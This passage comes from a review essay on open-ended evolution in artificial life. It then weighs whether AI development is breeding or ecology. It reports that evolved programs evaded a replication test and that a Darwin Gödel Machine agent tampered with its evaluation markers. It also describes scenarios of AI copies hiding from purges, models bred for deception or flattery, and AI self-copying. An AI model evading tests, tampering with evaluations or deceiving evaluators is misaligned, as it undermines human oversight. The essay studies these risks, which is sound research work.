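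Expansive and transformational open-endedness depend instead on the parts from which organisms are built and on the laws of their world. Taylor suggests two ways for evolution to reach new possibilities:

- A part may have properties in several domains. In his example, one cogwheel drives another. Adding a cam and a rod that strikes a metal sheet turns the rotation into regular sounds, which the original model did not include.
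- Parts may do something in combination that none of them does alone. Batteries joined in a row merely provide a higher voltage, but amino acids joined in the right order can form a protein that responds to light.

Most artificial worlds have simple parts with few properties, so they offer few such opportunities. A designer could provide richer physics or connect the system to outside resources. Trading agents on the internet, for example, might discover new sources of data.

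According to Taylor, the most impressive transformational novelties in artificial systems have occurred in physical hardware. One of his examples is the "evolved radio" of Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm to evolve circuits that oscillate. Some circuits did so by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. Evolution could produce this new kind of sense even though a designer had specified the fitness score, because real circuits have electromagnetic properties that nobody had to program. But this was a single novelty, and open-ended evolution requires a continuing series of them.

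Taylor's conclusion may go slightly too far, because although rich building blocks make a novelty possible, the form of selection can also affect whether it lasts long enough to lead to further ones. If a creature in Sims's contest evolved hearing, the trait would spread by selection only if it helped the creature to win the block. In a world with more ways to survive and reproduce, the same trait might help it to find food, avoid enemies or attract mates.

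### Genesis after the score is gone

In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) studied what happens when a population loses its score partway through evolution. The experiments used 512 agents on a grid of reacting chemicals. An initial score for gaining energy faded to zero over 2,000 generations, in runs of 10,000 (Sharma, 2026, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*).

The program continued to reject offspring whose genomes had too high a maintenance cost. Part of this cost was 0.005 × length^1.5, which is 5 for a genome of 100 units and 40 for one of 400 units. Sharma argues that this is a constraint and not a fitness function, because offspring either pass or fail and gain nothing from a lower cost. Another mechanism adjusted how strict the constraints were, with a target of keeping 70–90% of the population viable.

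Sharma counted a run as active if at least a tenth of genetic changes typically persisted for more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs stayed active, significantly more than under random search or ordinary novelty search. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 83%. The complexity of the agents' behaviour, measured by how well it compressed, levelled off at 140–155 in every active run. In those runs, genetic changes kept accumulating without the growth in complexity that Sharma required for open-endedness.

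In another experiment, agents could change their environment by secreting a long-lasting chemical. Ten runs used the real chemical. In ten sham runs, agents incurred the same penalty but released nothing. Complexity did not grow in either group over 50,000 generations, and the agents' actions were equally complex in both. Sharma concludes that modifying the environment was not enough to overcome the limit. However, the agents' listed senses cover two background chemicals and their own energy, but not the secreted chemical. If they could not sense it, they had little opportunity to adapt to it.

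A later version let the agents' neural networks grow, and evolved the environments as well. In one run, networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467. When Sharma capped them at 52, evolution stagnated after 1,200 generations with 3 species, compared with 12 in the uncapped run. This suggests that growth helped, although each condition had only one run. The large network worked normally with 80% of its connections removed, but its performance collapsed at 90%. Sharma argues from the collapse that the network was not bloated, but a bloated network would also be expected to work without 80% of its connections.

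### Whether Genesis removed the designer's preferences

Sharma describes these results as evolution after "complete fitness removal", but the program still used the designer's criteria to choose survivors. It compared agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. For example, an agent with values of 3, 5 and 2 dominates one with 2, 4 and 2, but not one with 5, 1 and 1, which does not dominate it either. With this method, called Pareto ranking, the designer does not have to decide how to weigh efficiency against resource acquisition. But the designer still selected the three qualities, and an agent gets no direct credit for any other advantage.

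The novelty archive is another source of preference. When novelty in the population fell too low, the program reintroduced stored genotypes it had classified as unusual, so a genotype could gain descendants because it was different by the designer's measure. The program also pruned lineages that became dominant, which meant a lineage could lose members because it had reproduced successfully.

Removing either Genesis's archive mechanism or its adjustment of constraints raised the failure rate from 42% to more than 90%. Genesis therefore shows that evolution can continue without a single overall score, but it does not show that endogenous fitness alone can sustain it.

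### An endless supply of possible entities

At the York workshop, Nathaniel Virgo argued that open-endedness is a property of the fitness landscape (the relation between possible organisms and their fitness) rather than of the evolutionary process. If so, a rich enough landscape might make changing environments and coevolution unnecessary. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models that help test this idea.

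The models score entities with a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. It can score entities of any size, so there are always new entities to score as long as entities can keep growing. For example, 1,000 types of particle can form about 500,000 pairs. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single particle will score about 0.999 and the best pair about 0.999998. Larger groups can score even higher.

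In one version without physical space, the program repeatedly draws two groups of particles and copies the one with the higher score. Horiguchi and Sayama report continuous adaptation and unbounded growth in group size. Because the designer's rule never changed, this is evidence that open-ended evolution doesn't require endogenous fitness, if growth in size is enough for open-endedness. But the population had little diversity, and a larger group has only a higher arbitrary score and no new abilities, which makes the result closer to Channon's growing strings than to the evolution of flight.

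A more recent version takes place on a grid, where each entity is a connected pattern of occupied cells. The program picks two occupied cells at random, compares the patterns they belong to, and copies the higher-scoring one over the other, with some cells dying or mutating. Horiguchi and Sayama also let the hash of both patterns together decide some contests, so that a pattern's success depended on its opponent. Populations explored the most kinds of pattern when this happened in about 40% of contests. When it happened in all of them, patterns stayed small and simple because that much frequency dependence left no consistent advantage for selection to favor.

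Grid size had an even larger effect. On grids of up to 300 cells per side, patterns usually stayed at two or three cells, yet new kinds kept appearing throughout runs of 20,000 steps. On larger grids, many runs ended with one enormous pattern that monopolized copying. The score did not reward size, but a pattern with 1% of the occupied cells entered about 2% of contests, so large patterns had more chances to reproduce.

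The edges of the small grids had prevented such takeovers by cutting off parts of growing patterns. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, a giant structure took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids. Its advantage came from occupying space rather than from the designer's score, so the endogenous part of fitness allowed a single structure to crowd out the rest.

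## Design features that move control of reproduction to the agents

In Hash Chemistry, the designer's rule copied patterns that won a contest, but the giant patterns also entered more contests because of their size. In many other systems, an agent's reproduction depends partly on the designer and partly on the agent's own traits. Six design features affect this balance: what makes the copies, what resources copying uses, what removes agents, whether lineages persist between runs, whether agents alter their own variation, and whether they influence their evaluator.

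### Copies granted and copies obtained

An equation that George Price published in 1970 helps to measure the balance. It gives the change in the average value of a trait, *z̄*, over one generation:

Δ*z̄* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*δ)] / *w̄*

Here *w* is an agent's number of copies, *w̄* is the population's average, and δ is the average difference in the trait between an agent's copies and the agent. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. If all copies are exact, δ is zero and only the covariance term remains.

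Suppose an agent's copies consist of *g* that the designer grants and *o* that the agent obtains through its own traits. The covariance then has two parts as well:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*g*, *z*) + Cov(*o*, *z*)

For example, two agents have a trait that helps them copy themselves, and two lack it. The designer grants one copy to each agent with the trait and two to each agent without it. The copies are exact and replace their parents.

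| Extra copies each trait-bearer obtains | Copies with the trait | Copies without it | Cov(*g*, *z*) | Cov(*o*, *z*) | Trait's new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The designer selects against the trait equally strongly in all three cases. If each agent with the trait makes one extra copy, the copies offset this selection and the trait's share stays at 0.5; if each makes two, the trait spreads.

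The number of copies obtained is negative if some of the granted copies fail. In the earlier example of useless code, selection gave each program 100 copies, but recombination damaged about 58 of A's and 14 of B's. B's useless code therefore spread because of the second part of the covariance.

Biased mutation belongs in the δ term. In the last row of the table, if a tenth of the trait-bearers' copies lost the trait, the trait's share would rise only to 0.54. When Claude rewrote prompts in populations without a market, any systematic drift towards longer prompts was biased mutation, not selection.

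Copies are harder to divide into granted and obtained when the two effects multiply. Suppose a program in Avida copies itself twice as efficiently as its rivals and also earns a reward that triples its processor time. It makes six copies for each one a rival makes. Efficiency alone would have added one copy and the reward alone two. The other two extra copies come from the combination, so no calculation can assign them to either one alone.

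### Making copies and paying for them

Mattiussi and Floreano explain that experimenters usually intervene in reproduction because their individuals do not truly reproduce themselves, so the experimenter must determine, at least partly, how many offspring each one has. Avida's programs, however, reproduce themselves, and *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) notes that their copying speed therefore depends on the genome.

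Agents' control over reproduction depends more on what triggers a copy than on who carries it out. In PolyWorld, the software builds every child, but it does so when agents mate, so their inherited behaviour affects how many children they have. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent edits a copy of its own code, but only after the system has chosen that parent. Agents that copy themselves without controlling the trigger can affect what their offspring are like, but have little influence over how many they have.

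An agent that can start the copying process still needs resources to finish it. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) compares Avida's rewarded computations, which earn processor time, to an organism's metabolism. The experimenter sets the rewards, but an agent that earns processor time can reproduce without first being ranked. In OpenLife, by contrast, agents could use money to keep running but not to reproduce, so even a profitable agent would not have spread.

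Even when reproduction uses energy, agents do not always have to gather energy first. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), where neural networks live on a grid, an agent needs at least 8 units of energy and an empty neighbouring cell to attempt reproduction. A successful parent loses 1 unit, or more if its species has over 40 members, but the newborn starts with 10. Unless other rules prevent it, the newborn can therefore reproduce before gathering any energy, and empty space may limit births more than energy does.

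Agents in this world trigger their own reproduction, but the designers also made it harder for any one type to take over. A parent whose species has 120 members uses 3 units per birth, and an attempt to reproduce succeeds 50% of the time instead of 70% if the empty cell has more than two genetically similar neighbours.

### Removing agents

Even if a person makes every copy, agents can influence which of them reproduce when their behavior affects which are removed. Mattiussi and Floreano mention a thought experiment by Valentino Braitenberg in which small vehicles drive around on a table. The experimenter copies vehicles, sometimes with mutations, and any vehicle that falls off the table is eliminated.

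Suppose there are always ten vehicles on the table and the experimenter copies one of them at random every minute. Each vehicle is then copied 0.1 times per minute on average. One that stays on the table for an hour is copied six times on average, and one that falls off after twenty minutes is copied twice. Vehicles that avoid the edge therefore become more common, even though the experimenter never compares them.

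This works because the experimenter chooses at random among the survivors. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, bankruptcy also removed agents, but the program bred only from the five most profitable survivors, so an agent that avoided bankruptcy still left no descendants as long as five others earned more.

Removal also matters because a new copy needs a place. In Avida, a newborn replaces a neighbour or its parent, so every birth also removes a program, and programs that copy faster crowd out the rest. If the experimenter controls removal instead, they can counteract any advantage programs gain by copying themselves, at least while the test for removal works.

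### Keeping lineages between runs

Most experiments discard their populations when they end, which limits how long traits can accumulate. Zhang and colleagues carried lineages into new runs in their work on hyperagents, whose editable code includes the step that proposes improvements. They took agents that had evolved to review papers and design rewards for robots, and used them to generate agents that grade solutions to mathematics problems.

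In one comparison, the improvement step was held fixed. Fifty rounds starting from the transferred agents produced graders with a median score of 0.630, while the original agent's graders scored 0. Transferring only the improvement step gave 0.620, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.100. The agents had inherited better ways of producing variants, such as recording performance and noting which changes had worked.

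The advantage was mostly an early one. In 200-round runs where the improvement step could also change, agents descended from the transferred ones reached 0.640 and those descended from the original reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers chose which agents to carry over, so persistence did not give these agents control of reproduction. The agents also ran in isolated containers without general access to the internet. A lineage would gain control only if its own traits affected whether it continued, for example if an agent could save its code where the next run would load it.

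### Programs that build their own offspring

Hyperagents use a language model to change their own variation, but Lee Spector had given this ability to much simpler programs in 2001. In this approach, autoconstructive evolution, each program contains both a solution to a problem and the code that produces its children. Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, describe a version called AutoDoG, which works as follows:

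1. The system chooses two parents. For each, it goes through the test cases in random order, and at each case it keeps only the programs that do best on it.
2. It runs one of the parents. That parent's code builds a child from both parents' genomes, for instance by copying, deleting or randomizing genes.
3. The child then produces several temporary offspring, with itself as the mate. It can join the population only if these offspring differ from it and from each other, and if some differ from it by different amounts.
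4. If the child fails this test, the system tries a random program. If that fails too, the system adds an empty one.

The third step prevents programs from cloning themselves. Spector and colleagues explain that if a cloning program performed reasonably well, its identical descendants would soon fill the population and evolution would end. For example, a cloner and an ordinary program might have the same score and ten children each. If all of the cloner's children keep that score but only three of the other program's do, the cloner's children make up 10 of the 13 with that score, or 77%. Hintze's language models evolved to copy themselves exactly for the same reason.

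Banning clones does not remove this advantage, because programs can still benefit by changing their children as little as the rule allows. Designers of earlier systems had to extend the ban to other unwanted forms of replication. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that AutoDoG's test does not ensure that descendants will differ in how they produce their own offspring, although variation cannot evolve without such differences.

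Earlier autoconstructive systems could solve only simple problems, such as finding the formula 5*x*² + *x* − 2. AutoDoG solved a harder programming exercise that involved replacing spaces in a text with line breaks. The evidence that its methods of variation evolved comes from single successful runs, and the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

AutoDoG's programs control more of their own variation than Avida's do, but less of their own reproduction. An AutoDoG program's code determines how its child is built, but the system selects which programs become parents.

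### Programs that evaded a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop programs from evolving faster replication. According to Lehman and colleagues, he was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to separate tolerance of mutations from the advantage of performing rewarded tasks. He therefore set the system to pause after every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and remove it if it replicated faster than its parent.

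Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave programs the same inputs. Programs had evolved to recognize these inputs and stop replicating, so the test showed no improvement. In the main environment, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

He then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because programs evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the task in the main environment.

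Even if only half of the fast-replicating mutants pass the test, they can soon outnumber ordinary programs. Suppose there are 100 ordinary programs and 100 mutants that can replicate twice as fast, and 50 of the mutants pass. If the ordinary programs only replace themselves in each generation, the 50 mutants grow to 100 after one generation and 200 after two, provided the system does not remove their descendants. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

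Those of Ofria's programs that happened to stop replicating in the test survived, and they left more offspring because they copied themselves outside it. They did not need to understand the test. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, a candidate that performed badly in the test would get a low score and few copies.

Agents can also influence an evaluation by changing its circumstances or by changing the evaluation function itself, a distinction Taylor makes. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted its markers changed the circumstances, because the counting procedure stayed the same but there were no markers left to count. The hyperagents that rewrote the rule for choosing parents changed part of the function. Ofria's programs changed neither, and only behaved differently during the test.

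### Faster search and slow correction

Agents that direct their own variation may adapt much faster than natural selection allows. Lo and Zhao compare three forms of evolution in a model where the best behaviour suddenly changes from choosing one of two actions 40% of the time to choosing it 60% of the time. Only one individual in 10,000 already behaves the new way when the change happens. They simulate how long each population would take, on average, to recover 99% of the growth it was losing.

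- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and the population adapts only as the rare lineage spreads. This takes about 145 generations.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the other individuals also learn, closing a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passing on the improvement. This takes 22 generations.
- In agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants of themselves and keep the best before learning. This takes 6.2 generations with one variant at a time and 3.9 with ten.

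The ranking depends partly on how effective learning is assumed to be. In this example, learning outpaces natural selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. Every variant also moves towards an external evaluator's target, and the evaluator identifies the best variant. The agents control how much they search, but not what counts as an improvement.

If the evaluator is mistaken, such agents reach the wrong target just as quickly, and natural selection then has to correct the population. In Lo and Zhao's model, the lineage with the correct behaviour eventually takes over, and the expected time depends on how much growth the mistaken lineage loses. The table gives approximate times for the correct lineage to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population after the mistaken lineage has reached the wrong target.

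| Evaluator's target, when 60% is best | Growth lost per generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 30 |
| 50% | 2% | 460 |
| 59% | 0.02% | 44,000 |

Natural selection corrects large errors quickly, while small ones do less harm but can last for a very long time. Correction also requires a lineage that keeps the right behaviour whatever the evaluator rewards. The model has no mutation, so if every lineage followed the evaluator, there would be no correct behaviour for selection to spread.

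### Which combinations matter

The table compares five systems in their usual forms.

| | Genetic algorithm | Population-based training | Avida | PolyWorld | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes copies | The software | The software | The programs | The software, when agents mate | The chosen parent edits a copy of its code |
| What pays for them | The designer's computing budget | The designer's computing budget | Processor time, partly earned through tasks | Energy from food | The designer's computing budget |
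| Who removes agents | The software, each generation | The software overwrites weak learners | Newborns replace neighbours or parents | Starvation, age and other agents | Nobody, once an agent is in the archive |
| What could start a new run | Saved strings | Saved weights and settings | Saved genomes | Saved genomes | Saved agents |
| Can agents alter their variation? | Only if the designer makes mutation rates heritable | Usually not | Partly, through their copying code | Only through inherited mutation settings | Yes, by changing how they edit code |
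| Can they influence their evaluation? | Through the score, or flaws in it | Through the score, or flaws in it | By changing how they copy or compete | By changing the conditions other agents face | Through the score, or by tampering with what it measures |

In all five systems, the experimenter decides whether anything survives the end of a run. An agent's sophistication is a poor guide to its control of reproduction. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have more control over how they vary than agents in the other four systems, but the software controls when each of them reproduces. PolyWorld's agents are far simpler and cannot build a child, yet they have more control over how many children they have.

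The most important design features are a heritable trait that affects when copying happens and access to the resources and space a copy needs, and agents need both. Avida and PolyWorld have both, although only Avida's programs copy themselves. Agents that can trigger copying cannot leave more offspring by triggering it more often if the designer gives each the same fixed number of births. If agents earn resources but cannot turn them into copies, they may live longer without leaving more offspring.

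Other features strengthen this combination. Agents that control their own variation can protect traits that help them reproduce, as cloning programs do. Agents that influence their evaluator can prevent the designer from removing those traits. Persistence between runs gives such traits time to build up, even if each run is short.

Agents can also gain control of reproduction without copying themselves. This would have happened if the hyperagents that chose parents had evolved a rule that always favoured their own lineage.

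### A test for natural selection

An experimenter can test whether agents have gained control in practice by removing the score and checking whether some heritable traits still lead to more offspring. In a genetic algorithm, removing the score means choosing parents at random. The designer's part of the covariance in Price's equation is then zero on average, so any remaining link between a trait and reproduction must come from chance or from copies that agents obtain or lose.

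Removing the designer's fitness criteria should affect these systems differently. If an ordinary genetic algorithm chose parents at random, high-scoring strings would no longer leave more copies. In Avida without task rewards, programs that copied themselves faster would still spread. In a self-sustaining PolyWorld population, the software no longer uses the score, so agents that fed and mated successfully would still have more children.

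Removing scores from the Darwin Gödel Machine would give a mixed result. The system would still sample more often from families like P's in the earlier example, because their cautious edits produce more working children. But the designers would keep some influence, because they require each child to be able to run and edit code.

The experimenter also needs a neutral control, like the one Yaeger and colleagues used in PolyWorld, which keeps the same numbers of births and deaths but picks at random which agents reproduce and which die. Chance can easily look like selection in a small population. If half the parents have a trait and the program draws ten offspring at random, there is a 38% chance that at least six will have it. With 100 offspring, the chance that at least 60 will have it is only about 3%.

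The control should keep the same mutation process so it also reveals any bias in the δ term. Stopping variation during the test is another way to deal with this bias. In its formal evaluation, *Neuroevolution Arena* makes every newborn an exact clone of one parent, so changes in the shares of different types come only from births and deaths.

If a trait spreads more without the score than in the neutral control, natural selection is the likely cause. But the test can miss natural selection that depends on the score, such as the kind that spreads useless code. To detect this kind, the experimenter has to keep the score and compare candidates that score equally well.

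Even then, a trait may spread only because it tends to occur alongside a useful one. Clune and colleagues avoided this problem in their contests by using organisms that differed only in mutation rate.

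## Whether current AI development is breeding or ecology

AI companies copy and modify their models and retire the ones that do badly, much as an experimenter would, but no single experimenter runs the industry. Researchers disagree about whether AI development is closer to breeding or to natural selection in the wild. The answer depends on who controls which systems get copied when many companies and users choose among them, and it affects which traits are likely to spread.

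### Competition among developers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ, new ones resemble earlier ones because developers adjust existing models or reuse the same designs and training data, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks counts both copying and imitation as inheritance, so a system's traits can be passed on even if it never reproduces.

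In one of his examples, users adopted the Chrome web browser for features such as tabbed browsing and abandoned Internet Explorer, which was slow and failed on many websites. Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome, so the technology spread to a rival even though no browser copied itself.

Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to favour selfish AIs, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects that it will do better and that competitors will adopt similar agents. He also points out that a product can spread merely by appearing useful.

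The argument that AI systems can evolve is good, but whether they become selfish also depends on what people reward and can detect. If breaking the law earns an extra 10 a year and carries a 5% chance of a fine of 100, the lawbreaking agent gains 5 on average. If the fine is 300, it loses 5 on average, and the same competition favours the law-abiding agent.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

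The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a bare minimum. They use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework of Darwinian spaces, which places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. The dimensions include how accurate copying is, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

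AI development differs from typical Darwinian evolution. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so lineages become tangled instead of branching separately. Developers can make large planned changes instead of waiting for small mutations to accumulate. They also have some idea of what a change will do and which results they want. Boudry and Friederich think this foresight matters most in selection, since a breeder can steer a population even when its mutations are random.

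AI has been compared to domesticated species. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

Hendrycks, like Godfrey-Smith, thinks the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting traits. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing, so meekness spread through a process that met all of Lewontin's conditions. Breeders of fighting dogs selected for aggression instead. Domestication therefore does not guarantee safety, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

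Competition between breeders need not erode safety. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Boudry and Friederich note that the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But passengers hear about crashes, whereas customers may not notice that an AI system only appears useful. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are opaque, and compare developers to farmers before modern genetics, whose new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous. The comparison supports their claim that people can select without understanding the mechanism, but it also shows that breeders can get traits they never wanted.

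Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They add that sufficiently intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind even without human control.

### The case that AI is moving towards an ecosystem

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They think recent methods are pushing AI towards ecosystem scenarios, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example.

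One of their reasons is that many people now select AI systems without coordinating. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also happens at several stages. A company may first select for docility. Online platforms may then favour variants that hold people's attention or get past filters, and adversaries may favour those useful for attacks.

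They also worry that developers who select for intelligence may make AI better at deceiving the people who control it, whereas breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from the farm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, adds that an organism can manipulate another without being more intelligent, as the rabies virus does with mammals.

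Finally, they argue that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For example, a million AI copies might be running on other people's computers, including a thousand that are good at hiding. If a purge removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide, the hidden copies make up about 5% of the survivors. If the survivors multiply equally and a second purge works the same way, their share rises to 71%. Ofria's programs evolved to evade a test in much the same way.

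This effect requires survivors that can multiply without permission. A company that deletes 99% of a faulty model's copies from its own machines can stop copying the rest. The argument is therefore a good reason to prevent an AI ecosystem from forming, because one would be hard to remove, but it is not evidence that one is forming now.

### Boudry's objections and the rejoinder

Boudry correctly objects that humans set the benchmarks in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so its agents are still domesticated. The hyperagents that used inherited code to choose parents would have been a better example of a shift in control, although researchers still ran the experiment and set the tests.

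Boudry answers the worry about intelligence by pointing out that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and these programs far surpass human grandmasters without being any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry and Friederich note that it has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with this self-knowledge. The chess example shows that a system can become strong at a task without developing a desire to escape, but it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use other computers.

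Boudry also argues that deception would count as a product of natural selection only if deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations. At present, companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which selects against deception, but only when the companies detect it.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 independent tests have a 90% chance of missing the failure. Müller and colleagues add that a deceptive agent could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including reproduction with inherited variation.

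Researchers have already shown experimentally that some AI systems can copy themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty about timing is no reason to delay regulation if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

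The problem of rare failures shows that breeding can be dangerous, which Boudry and Friederich had already granted, but it does not show that humans have lost control of reproduction. Self-copying is more relevant to that question, but the copies would form an evolving population only if they kept finding computers to run on and some inherited differences that helped them do so.

### When many breeders act like an environment

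Boudry replies that selectors who don't coordinate are still breeders. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan. People who select AI systems for attacks or for addictiveness are breeders too, because they get traits they value. Boudry adds that selectors with different aims should produce many kinds of AI, which makes it less likely that all of them will become selfish.

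The history of domestication may help Boudry less than this suggests. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, write that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control alone, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Darwin also described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without intending to, by keeping the animals they like best.

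bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, goes further and argues that developers' choices already amount to natural selection. On this view, the replicators are the traits and patterns of weights that get a model copied, and they no more need to copy themselves than a gene needs to build its own body. It is true that reproduction does not require self-copying, as PolyWorld showed. But the same description fits the genes of a poodle, which spread because people like fluffy dogs, so it does not settle who controls the selection.

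Scattered human choices can still have results that nobody chose, especially when people with different aims share a preference. Suppose that many groups of users want AI models for different tasks, but every group copies flattering models 20% more often than other models. The models will diversify by task, as dogs did, but flattering models will also grow from 1% of copies to half in about 25 rounds of copying, even if no user wants flattery to be so common. Diverse aims don't protect against a harmful trait that helps models get copied in most niches.

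The answer also depends on whether anyone can end a lineage. A company can withdraw a model that only it holds, but a model with public weights disappears only if every holder deletes it. If 1,000 people have a copy and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it after a warning, the chance that they all do is about 0.004%. Unlike a neglected dog breed, which dies out, a stored model can be copied again years later.

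Automatic rules weaken control in another way. A company might run more copies of whichever agents earn the most, without checking how they earn it. Customers' payments would then determine which agents multiply, and the company might notice a harmful trait only after it had spread. In the market experiment, a charge for tokens destroyed accuracy, which shows how a simple payment rule can spread a harmful trait.

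| Arrangement | Who decides on a new copy | Who can end a lineage |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps its models private | The company | The company |
| Users copy and modify public weights | Each user | Only all the holders together |
| Software copies the agents that earn most | A rule that the company wrote | The company, if it notices the problem |
| Agents obtain computers and copy themselves | The agents | Whoever can find and stop every copy |

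Boudry is right that the first arrangement is breeding, even when the breeder makes mistakes. Public weights are a mixed case because people decide on each copy but nobody controls the whole population, so their combined choices can act like an environment. The last arrangement is fully an ecosystem. Most AI development is still breeding, because people choose which systems get copied, either directly or through rules they can change. Müller and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn that open copying and automated deployment weaken this control than when they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine.

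### A model in which humans allocate the computers

Breeders might also lose control of what evolves while keeping full control of reproduction. Harris (2026) studies this possibility in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, AI programs design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. The possible programs form an endless tree in which each step leads from a program to one it might design, and a lineage never returns to an earlier program.

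Let *y*ₘ(*t*) be the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, *f*ₘ the resources that humans allocate to its descendants, and *Q*ₙₘ the chance that it designs program *n* as its successor. The amount of program *n* in the next generation is then

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ × *f*ₘ × *y*ₘ(*t*)

In the model, humans control *f*, which Harris calls fitness, but not *Q*. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its AIs cannot change how they design successors in response to each other or to human behaviour.

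A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After ten, A's line still has 3 members and B's has 512. Giving resources to the best current program therefore does not ensure that its lineage will last.

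Fitness does not have to rise. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls because humans have nothing better to choose. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two further assumptions: fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay just like it.

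Without locking, a program's advantage can be lost through the design of its successors. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2, but only a tenth of its successors are as good as it is and the rest fail. The good part of its line is multiplied by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 each generation, so it shrinks. A locked copy passes on its fitness every time, so its line doubles each generation. Cloning programs had the same advantage in autoconstructive evolution, and Spector and colleagues had to ban them.

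Harris then supposes that humans can be fooled, so that an AI's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving evaluators. Evolution selects for both. For instance, an honest AI with an ability of 8 receives fewer resources than one with an ability of 7 that gains another 3 by deception. This is a serious problem for the view that domestication will keep AI docile, because the humans in the model control all the resources and still breed deceptive AIs.

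The result depends on deception continuing to work, but evaluators who discover it can change the criteria, as Boudry says companies do. The model therefore describes deception that evaluators fail to catch, and does not predict how common such deception will be.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for flattering or misleading a human judge. But it would not stop an agent from tampering with the test, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and it would give no weight to qualities that are hard to measure.

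### Measuring when a system can become a lineage

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would check an AI system and the software around it for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
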